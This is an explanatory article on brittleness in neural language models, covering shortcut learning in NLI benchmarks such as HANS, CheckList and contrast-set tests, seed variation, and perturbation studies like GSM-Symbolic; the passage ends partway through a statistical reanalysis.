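# Brittleness in neural language models, and whether retraining on new inputs reduces it

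## What brittleness means and what counts as refinement

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Researchers call it brittle when its accuracy drops sharply after a change in the input that would not trouble a competent person. They have documented the problem in sentence classifiers from 2018 and chatbots from 2026, and have often proposed the same remedy: find inputs that break the model, train it on them, and repeat.

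A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a simple example. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single run, 42 chose walking. Over ten runs each, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5% chose driving, so the "competent person" in the definition has to be someone paying attention, which the average respondent to an online poll may not be.

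To find out what determines the answer, Li and colleagues compared the original destination with a coffee shop, for which walking would be right. In seven models with public weights, they varied the distance to each destination from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model preferred walking. The preference fell along the same S-shaped curve for both destinations. Needing the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In the six models that failed, this shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and their answers switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh model answered correctly mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away.

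Newer models get the original question right. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll that ran each model once, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 all chose driving. This is weak evidence that the brittleness is gone, since a famous question and its answer may well have entered the training data. Li and colleagues also tested the July 2026 versions of ten slightly older models on similar but less famous questions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

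Such errors can be dangerous in medicine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a volunteer who told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about a "terrible headache". The model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that might have killed the patient in the scenario. Subtle differences in how volunteers described the symptoms greatly changed the advice, and the researchers could not explain why.

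### Transformers, BERT and GPT-style models

Nearly all of these models are Transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A Transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Next comes attention, the step that mixes information between positions. From each token's vector the model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

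$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

$d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. In "the dog that chased the cats is tired", the vector at "tired" can take most of its sum from "dog", although "cats" is nearer. The model runs several attention calculations in parallel, then a small network processes each position separately. The model repeats these steps in each layer, and a last step converts the final vectors into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that occurred and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these calculations, to make that token more probable.

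Recurrent networks, the earlier standard, processed text one token at a time. A Transformer handles all positions at once, which makes training much faster on parallel hardware. However, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

The two families of Transformer that matter for the study of brittleness differ in what the model has to predict. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to fill in missing words. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a blank symbol, and had the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence really followed another. They reported that this helped, but according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023),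 later work dropped it because it made little difference.

Fine-tuning follows this general stage and consists of further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For example, a researcher might add one output layer to BERT and adjust all the weights using a few hundred thousand labelled sentence pairs. In 2018 this took at most an hour on a single specialised processor. The process produces a separate classifier for each task. BERT's successors RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA keep both stages but change details of the network or its training.

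A GPT-style model predicts the next token, and each position can draw only on the tokens to its left. This suits it to writing, because it can append its prediction to the text and predict again. Today's chatbots are GPT-style models with further training in following instructions. Failure is easier to measure in a fine-tuned BERT, which picks one label from a short list, so researchers can simply count its errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that robustness is less well defined for open-ended text, because there is no fully reliable way to score an answer against a reference.

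Much of the evidence on BERT-style models comes from natural language inference (NLI), a labelling task in which the model decides whether one text follows from another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a premise about two dogs running through a field. "There are some animals outdoors" follows from the premise, so its label is "entailment". "Pets are sitting" conflicts with it and is labelled "contradiction". A sentence about puppies chasing a stick near a boy is labelled "neutral" because it could be true or false given the premise. On MultiNLI, a collection with about 392,000 training pairs, the larger BERT model chose the right label 86.7% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

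### Why a good test score guarantees so little

That 86.7% is an average over a particular source of sentences. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training examples, meaning the probability $P(x)$ with which their source produces each possible input $x$. Let $y(x)$ be the correct answer and $f(x)$ the model's. The model's average error on $P$ is

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y(x)]$$

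where the bracketed term equals 1 if the model is wrong on $x$ and 0 if it is right. An ordinary test estimates this number by holding back some examples from the same source. Inputs from $P$ are in-distribution. If the model later meets inputs from a different distribution $Q$, those are out-of-distribution, and what matters to its users is $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$, the same sum with $Q(x)$ in place of $P(x)$. Wang and colleagues define robustness in just these terms, as accuracy on a distribution other than the training one.

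Low error on $P$ by itself implies nothing about error on $Q$. Suppose inputs from a set $A$ turn up once in 10,000 draws from $P$, and we change a good model so that it is wrong on everything in $A$ and unchanged elsewhere. Its error on $P$ rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for a test of a few thousand examples to detect. If $Q$ produces only inputs from $A$, the model's error on $Q$ is 100%. If $P$ never produces inputs from $A$, no test drawn from $P$ can reveal the defect, however large it is.

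A guarantee requires a further assumption, such as that $Q$ makes no input more than $c$ times as likely as $P$ does. Then each term of the sum grows by a factor of at most $c$, so $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\leq c\cdot\mathrm{err}_P(f)$, and a model with 4% error on $P$ has at most 20% on $Q$ when $c=5$. Language rarely meets this condition, because people keep producing sentences that the training source would almost never have produced. One could instead assume that the model reaches its answers by a rule that still holds under $Q$. Low error on $P$ cannot establish that, because a shortcut (a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general) also lowers that error.

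None of this proves that a model will fail on new inputs, and sometimes its score barely drops. BERT scored 85.9% on MultiNLI's second test set, which comes from kinds of writing absent from the training data, less than a point below its score on the first. Other changes of source lower scores more. By 2023, more than 20 models had beaten the human baseline on GLUE, a widely used set of language tasks that includes MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues report that on GLUE-X, which tests the same skills on data from other sources, the best model averaged 74.6% and people averaged 80.1%.

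### Three kinds of hard input

What accuracy on $Q$ measures depends on where $Q$ comes from. Often $Q$ comes from a different source than the training data, as when a classifier trained on product reviews receives clinical notes, text in another dialect, or a newly collected data set for the same task. Nobody chose these inputs with the model in mind, so accuracy on them is a fair estimate of how well the model will do for people who write that way.

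When someone chooses inputs because they break a model, the failure rate depends on how hard they searched and which model they targeted. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 requests that invite a calculation but rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. A strong model attempted each draft. If it spotted the problem in a naturally worded draft, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better, and only drafts that produced a failure could enter the final set. The best of 12 models then avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight avoided it in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates for everyday requests. The same caution applies to adversarial data collection, where people write the inputs, and to perturbations, which are small edits that a program or a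 person makes to an existing input.

New combinations of familiar parts are hard for another reason. A model may have seen many questions about who directed a film and about who produced and edited one, but never a question about who directed and edited one. The combination has probability zero under $P$ even though each part is common, so no finite $c$ exists and the bound above gives no guarantee. Researchers call success on such inputs compositional generalization.

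A single input can belong to more than one of these groups, but researchers still have to judge a remedy on each group separately, because progress on one may not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues cite a finding from image recognition that robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones. In 2021, they considered the matter under-explored for language.

### The refinement loop

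The remedy is to find inputs on which the model fails, label them with correct answers, retrain the model, and test it again. One pass through these steps is a round. Labelling takes care. Wang and colleagues note that automated edits meant to preserve the correct answer quite often change it, or produce text on which human judges disagree. Training on such items teaches the model errors.

Retraining on failures from a search with distribution $R$ replaces $P$ with the mixture $P'=(1-\lambda)P+\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ is the failures' share of the new training data. Because $P'(x)$ is never less than $\lambda R(x)$, the earlier bound applies with $c=1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 10% and the error on fresh examples from the mixture is 2%, the error on fresh examples from the same search is at most 20%. For inputs from anywhere else, the construction with the set $A$ works against $P'$ as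 it did against $P$. A round of retraining can therefore protect against the kind of failures the search was finding, but any further protection depends on how the model generalizes, which has to be tested by experiment.

Retraining changes the model's weights. Correcting an answer within a conversation does not, and the next conversation starts from the same model.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured this kind of self-repair in code generation. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 had up to five tries at short Python problems and received the error message after each failure. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval (164 problems) and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP (257 problems). However, the error messages came from the same tests that scored the answers. Arimbur also compared self-repair with five independent tries in four of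 the models, and the independent tries did about as well.

Self-repair can introduce bugs when a model has no test results to work from. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models look for bugs repeatedly, and overall the models broke working programs at least as often as they repaired faulty ones.

One test of whether retraining has worked is whether the model now handles unseen cases of the same failure. A model retrained on car-wash questions, for example, should also handle questions about the tyre shop. The test has to include cases without the hidden requirement that the car be there, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, because a model that always answers "drive" gets every car-washing question right. Li and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in Claude Opus 4.6. It met the hidden requirement in essentially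 every sample that had one, but after a small edit removed the requirement, it still acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of samples. Human raters did so in about 10%.

The bound does not guarantee that retraining helps on other kinds of input, such as text from a new source or new combinations of familiar parts. Retraining can also damage the model's old skills, because the model uses the same weights for every task. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

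A fair test of whether the gain from retraining lasts is to search the retrained model for new failures and measure how much effort it takes to find the next one. A higher score on the old failures is not enough, because those inputs were chosen because the previous version got them wrong, and a different model of equal quality would also tend to do better on them.

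## How models learn shortcuts instead of the task

Fine-tuning lowers a model's average error on the training examples. Any feature that predicts the label helps to lower that error, even if it is unrelated to the task.

Suppose each example has one of two equally common labels, and a true rule always gives the right one. A cue, such as a particular word, agrees with the rule in 98% of the training examples. If the cue indicates the wrong label in a share $r$ of inputs, a model that uses only the cue has accuracy $1-r$. It therefore scores 98% on a test from the same source as the training data, and 0% on a test where the cue is always wrong. A model that follows the true rule but errs on 3% of inputs, regardless of the cue, scores 97% on both tests, so it does worse on the first test than the model that uses only the cue.

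Training works with a smoother measure than the error count. It lowers the average of $-\ln p$, called the loss, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model with no information gives each label 50% and has a loss of 0.693. A model that follows the cue with 98% confidence has a loss of

$$-0.98\ln 0.98-0.02\ln 0.02\approx 0.098$$

so the cue alone removes 86% of the loss. In a training set of 100,000 examples, 2,000 go against the cue. They push the model to rely on it less, but the other 98,000 push back just as hard, since 2,000 × 0.98 = 98,000 × 0.02. To lower the loss further, the model has to use something besides the cue. The true rule would do, but so would memorising the 2,000 exceptions, or a second cue that accounts for most of them.

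### Guessing the label from half the input

Researchers found cues like this in natural language inference by hiding one sentence of each pair from the classifier. The Stanford collection, SNLI, has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time.

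In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores 35.4%.

The cues come from the writers' habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add "nobody" or "no", or to write that the people in it are sleeping. A quick way to write something that must be true is to replace "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these general terms, because their worked example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment. For a sentence that might be true, many writers added a purpose, such as earning money for the family. Length is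 also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier's score reflects many small cues.

Other datasets have the same problem as SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural classifier that saw only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of the ten, it did better than always guessing the most common label. Relative to this baseline, the gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses. But the classifier also scored 86.6% on a dataset that a program had generated from older annotations, beating the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a model that could see the premise.

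These results show that the cues exist, but not that ordinary models rely on them. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. They then ran three full models, which saw both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap fits that conclusion, but hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a doubtful label, and 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would get.

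Deleting easy examples from the training data does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those. Having a language model write the sentences does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar cues. SNLI remains in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction.

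### Word overlap and the HANS test

Some cues lie in the relation between the two sentences, so hiding the premise would not reveal them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were predicting entailment from shared words. They described three rules of thumb that a model might pick up:

- Lexical overlap: predict entailment if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.
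- Subsequence: predict entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- Constituent: predict entailment if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

MultiNLI contains 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle those without abandoning the overlap rule by also learning that a missing "not" means contradiction. Only the other 128 examples, in a training set of 392,702, contradict the rule in ways this extra cue doesn't cover.

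To find out which rule a model had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set (a test set built to expose one suspected weakness). A program generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. The rules of thumb give the right label for half of the templates and the wrong label for the rest. Every sentence describes something plausible, and every verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in the constructions that HANS uses, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a failure. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for a BERT model that scored 84% on MultiNLI.

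| Rule of thumb | A pair that it gets wrong | Training examples for and against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

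BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as did three older kinds of network, which mostly scored below 10% where the rules fail. If the odd sentences had merely confused the models, they would have made errors on both labels. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but crowd workers scored nearly the same on both labels, averaging 76%. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd average excludes 105 of the 200 participants because they missed at least one easy control question.

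BERT could probably represent the grammar it needed, even though it scored 0% when subject and object changed places. Earlier work had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues argue that MultiNLI gave the model too little evidence of how that information bears on inference. BERT labelled nearly all of HANS correctly after they added similar examples to its training data, which supports their explanation.

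### A near-human score on arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, investigated BERT's suspiciously high score on a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Choosing well seems to require knowledge of search engines and monopolies that the task does not supply. BERT's best run still reached 77% after fine-tuning on just 1,210 arguments, while people without training scored 80%.

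Niven and Kao then retrained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason. Its best run reached 71%. The word "not" explains part of this result. In 64% of the arguments, "not" appears in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption is the right one 61% of the time. In the test portion, that assumption is right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have been using other cues as well.

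Niven and Kao then removed the advantage by adding a copy of each argument with the opposite claim, which made the other assumption the right one. Any model that ignores the claim gets exactly one of each pair right, so it scores 50%. After training on the original arguments, BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53%.

Niven and Kao conclude that cues explain BERT's whole score and that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. One of their supporting arguments is weak because it compares the best runs of separately trained models, and scores varied widely between runs. In that comparison, adding the reason raises the best score by four points and adding the claim raises it by two, which together make up the difference between 71% and 77%. The balanced test is much better evidence, but it concerns one model trained on a very small data set and does not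 settle what a model could learn from more arguments.

### Simple sentences and small edits

HANS and the balanced arguments each test for a cue that someone already suspected. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offered a more general method called CheckList, which they borrowed from software testing. The tester lists abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

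- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the negation comes at the end, the commercial systems failed 90% to 100% of the time, BERT 85% and RoBERTa 7%. An ordinary test would not have revealed BERT's problem, because BERT was 91.5% accurate on the film-review sentences that contained a negation, where other words usually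 indicate the sentiment.

A large BERT model reached an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right one. But when Ribeiro and colleagues told the model that one person was an editor and another an actor, and asked who was not an actor, it failed every time. When the text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, it named the man as the doctor in 89.1% of cases. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly named the woman in 3.2%.

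Extreme failure rates on these tests are hard to interpret because many of the tests have the same correct answer for every example. In a task about spotting duplicate questions, one test asks about a person's life before and after taking a job, and the answer is always "not duplicates". BERT failed 100% of these pairs and RoBERTa failed none, yet RoBERTa failed 34.4% on a similar test about eating before and after 10pm. A perfect score may reflect a tendency to give the answer that happens to be correct more than an understanding of "before" and "after". The test sentences are also made from templates, and real users seldom write sentences like them, so CheckList is better at finding faults than at estimating how often people will meet them. In a trial, 18 participants each had two hours to write minimum functionality tests. Those who received CheckList's list of abilities and its tools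 for filling in templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those without help.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, started from real test examples. Experts, in most cases the people who had made the data set, edited each example slightly so that its correct answer changed. For example, a film review that called the jokes "copious" but the film a failure might become favourable after a few phrases were replaced. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The editors did not look at any model's answers, so the results do not depend on one model's peculiarities.

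If an edit reverses the right answer but leaves a cue in place, a model that uses only the cue gives the same answer to both versions and gets exactly one right. Gardner and colleagues therefore report consistency, the share of examples for which the model answers every version correctly. They tested ten data sets, each with a model at or near the best of its time. Scores were lower on the edited examples than on the originals for all ten. The drop was 4.6 points for judging whether an argument supports a claim, 9.6 for film reviews and 25.7 for DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic.

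Some of the drop in the model's scores comes from added difficulty. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, their score fell by 0.4 points on the film reviews. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1.

Low consistency is not always a sign of a shortcut, because consistency also falls when a model makes unrelated errors on the two versions. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions. Unrelated errors would give a consistency of 79%, close to the actual 77.8%. A program for analysing grammar gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. It had to decide whether a phrase beginning with "with" belongs to the verb or the noun in "demanded talks with…". "With great urgency" belongs to "demanded", while "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". The program scored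 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions. Unrelated errors would give a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias towards one of the two words, whatever follows "with".

Gardner and colleagues add that such tests can show that a model has not learned the right rule but cannot confirm that it has, because no set of edits covers every case.

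### Identical training, different rules

In the toy case, the cue and the true rule had slightly different training scores. Real data often fit several rules about equally well, in which case the data do not determine which one a model will learn. Researchers call this underspecification.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured the effect of the random seed, a number that determines the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained weights and examples and changing only the seed. The copies performed similarly on MultiNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

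On the HANS examples where the lexical overlap rule fails, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On examples that swapped the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. An ordinary test could not have distinguished the best copies from the worst. Not all the failures depended on chance, however, as no copy scored above 4% on a group of examples in which the premise was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the hypothesis reversed who had helped whom.

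*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. The weights of the models that did well on the overlap examples lie in one region of low loss, and the weights of those that followed the overlap rule lie in another, with higher loss in between. More training on the same data would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind of model into the other.

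This variation also means that a convincing test of a remedy needs several runs before and after. The single BERT model in the original HANS paper scored 16% on the examples that break the overlap rule, while the 100 copies averaged 28%. If a researcher retrained one model and its score rose from 16% to 45%, a different seed could account for the whole gain.

### What newer models changed

Most of these failures were found in models from 2018 and 2019, which were already an improvement on earlier ones. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on one source of text and tested them on another, using seven data sets. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, an older recurrent network's score fell by over 35% on the new source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on the telephone conversations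 in MultiNLI scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps in score between sources, but pretraining on more varied text seemed to help.

This is consistent with the HANS results, because Hendrycks and colleagues measured robustness to new kinds of text, whereas HANS measures what happens when a cue fails. Crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses for letters and telephone calls under the same instructions, so cues from their writing habits are likely to appear in both. A model can rely on such a cue without losing accuracy when the topic or style changes.

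Newer models have also improved on tests where cues fail. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) illustrates this with a 2017 test by Jia and Liang, in which a program adds a misleading sentence to a SQuAD passage. The added sentence fools many models but not people. On the harder of the test's two versions, ReasoNet, a leading system of 2017, had an F1 score of 39, while BERT-Base scored 64 in 2018 and XLNet-Base scored 69 in 2019. Scores on the unaltered passages rose only from 81 to 89, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 20.

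Bowman complained that researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. In a sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference, none examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Newer models can behave very differently. On a small commonsense test where BERT did slightly worse than chance, its successor DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman argues that understating what systems can do damages researchers' credibility and leaves society less prepared for the effects of stronger ones.

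Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, ran the old tests on more than 20 newer or larger models, with up to 13 billion weights. Some problems had largely gone away. For 14 pairings of training and test sources that researchers still used, at least one model scored above 90% on the source it was trained on and no more than three points lower on the other. But on the harder Jia and Liang test, the best score was 84.1, about ten points below the same model's score on ordinary SQuAD.

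The best scores on HANS were still only 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents, compared with 98.9% for lexical overlap. All 19 models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions exceeded 89% on the standard test, but none passed even 45% of the CheckList tests, each of which required 95% accuracy. Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the gains levelled off, and accuracy on some individual tests fell by ten points from one size to the next. Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion weights, was much more consistent than the 2020 models on the contrast sets for four data sets, including film reviews. On others, such as DROP, its consistency did not improve as much as its ordinary score. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not help on any of them.

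Better training data changed the HANS result. When Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-weight model on WANLI, a newer and higher-quality NLI collection, it no longer broke down on any part of HANS. Its accuracy on WANLI itself was a modest 78.3%. Increasing model size alone had not prevented these failures with the older collections, which suggests the shortcuts had more to do with the data than with the models' capacity.

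Gupta and colleagues' models also date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards, so their scores may not hold for current models. Evidence on chat models is harder to interpret. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argues that high test scores still overstate what language models can reliably do. One result Fodor reviews resembles HANS: ChatGPT beat people at recognising grammatical sentences but was right about only 35% of ungrammatical ones, against 75% for people. Part of that pattern could come from a bias towards answering "grammatical". In a weaker example, models trained on neuroscience articles with every character in reverse order predicted the results of studies about as well as models trained on normal text. Fodor takes this to mean that the models do not use the features people use. But reversing the text removes no information, so a model could learn the same relationships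 from it. Bowman's warning also applies, since most of the systems Fodor discusses are GPT-4 or older.

The walk-or-drive questions that Li and colleagues asked models in 2026 are a more recent example and closer to the toy case. Walking is usually better for a short distance, so distance is a good cue, but it misleads when the trip is to a car wash. For MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues could count the training examples that supported or contradicted each rule of thumb. But companies rarely publish the text that chat models learn from, so outside researchers usually have to infer a model's cues from its answers, as Li and colleagues did.

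## Sensitivity to wording, typing errors and changed numbers

In a perturbation test, a researcher takes problems with known answers, makes small edits whose effects on the answers are also known, and compares the model's accuracy on the original and edited versions. This doesn't require access to the training text. CheckList and contrast sets use the same idea. Much of the recent work uses grade-school arithmetic, where a program can check the answers and recompute them when the numbers change.

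The usual source is GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems. In one of them, Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question asks for the total. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. Three edits with known effects are:

- **Changed numbers:** with 30 friends and "a fifth as many" clips, the same calculation gives 30 + 6 = 36.
- **Reordered premise:** the problem first says that Natalia sold half as many clips in May as in April, and only then gives the April figure. The answer is still 72.
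- **Irrelevant clause:** the problem adds that five of the April clips were blue. The answer is still 72.

A wrong answer is evidence of brittleness only if the edited question still has the answer used for scoring, and each kind of edit can accidentally change that answer. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, use the renumbered version above and warn against writing "5 clips" for "a fifth as many", which would make the answer 35. A typing error that turns 48 into 84 makes the right answer 126. The extra clause about five blue clips would change the answer if it said that friends had returned them. Even the original question assumes that each friend bought one clip.

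Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions. The model got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the altered version right in five. If the edits made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 1% suggests, however, because the pairs come from only 100 underlying problems, and a single problem can account for several of the 18.

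### GSM-Symbolic and its claim about reasoning

Kutakh's altered problems come from *GSM-Symbolic*, a test that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple built in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the 100 originals than the middle of their range of scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the other models had seen the original problems in training.

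They were also concerned that scores varied so much between sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, even though every version of a problem needs the same reasoning. But scores will vary like this for any model that makes occasional errors. If a model had an 85% chance of solving each question, its scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically span about 16 points. Real questions differ in difficulty, which narrows the expected span, but a range of 12 to 15 points is not surprising in itself.

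In the best-known result, adding an irrelevant clause to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65% in the worst case. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question first helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all.

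Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and reproduced steps from their training data. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites the 65% figure as a drop in language model accuracy, without mentioning that it comes from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights.

### Which drops survive a significance test

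Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the names-and-numbers part of the test on 20 of the 25 models. For each model they fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a_t+b\,v$$

where $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $a_t$ reflects how easy template $t$ is for that model, and $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. A negative $b$ means that the new versions are harder. To find out whether chance could explain the value of $b$, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation, 2,000 times in all. They drew whole templates because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

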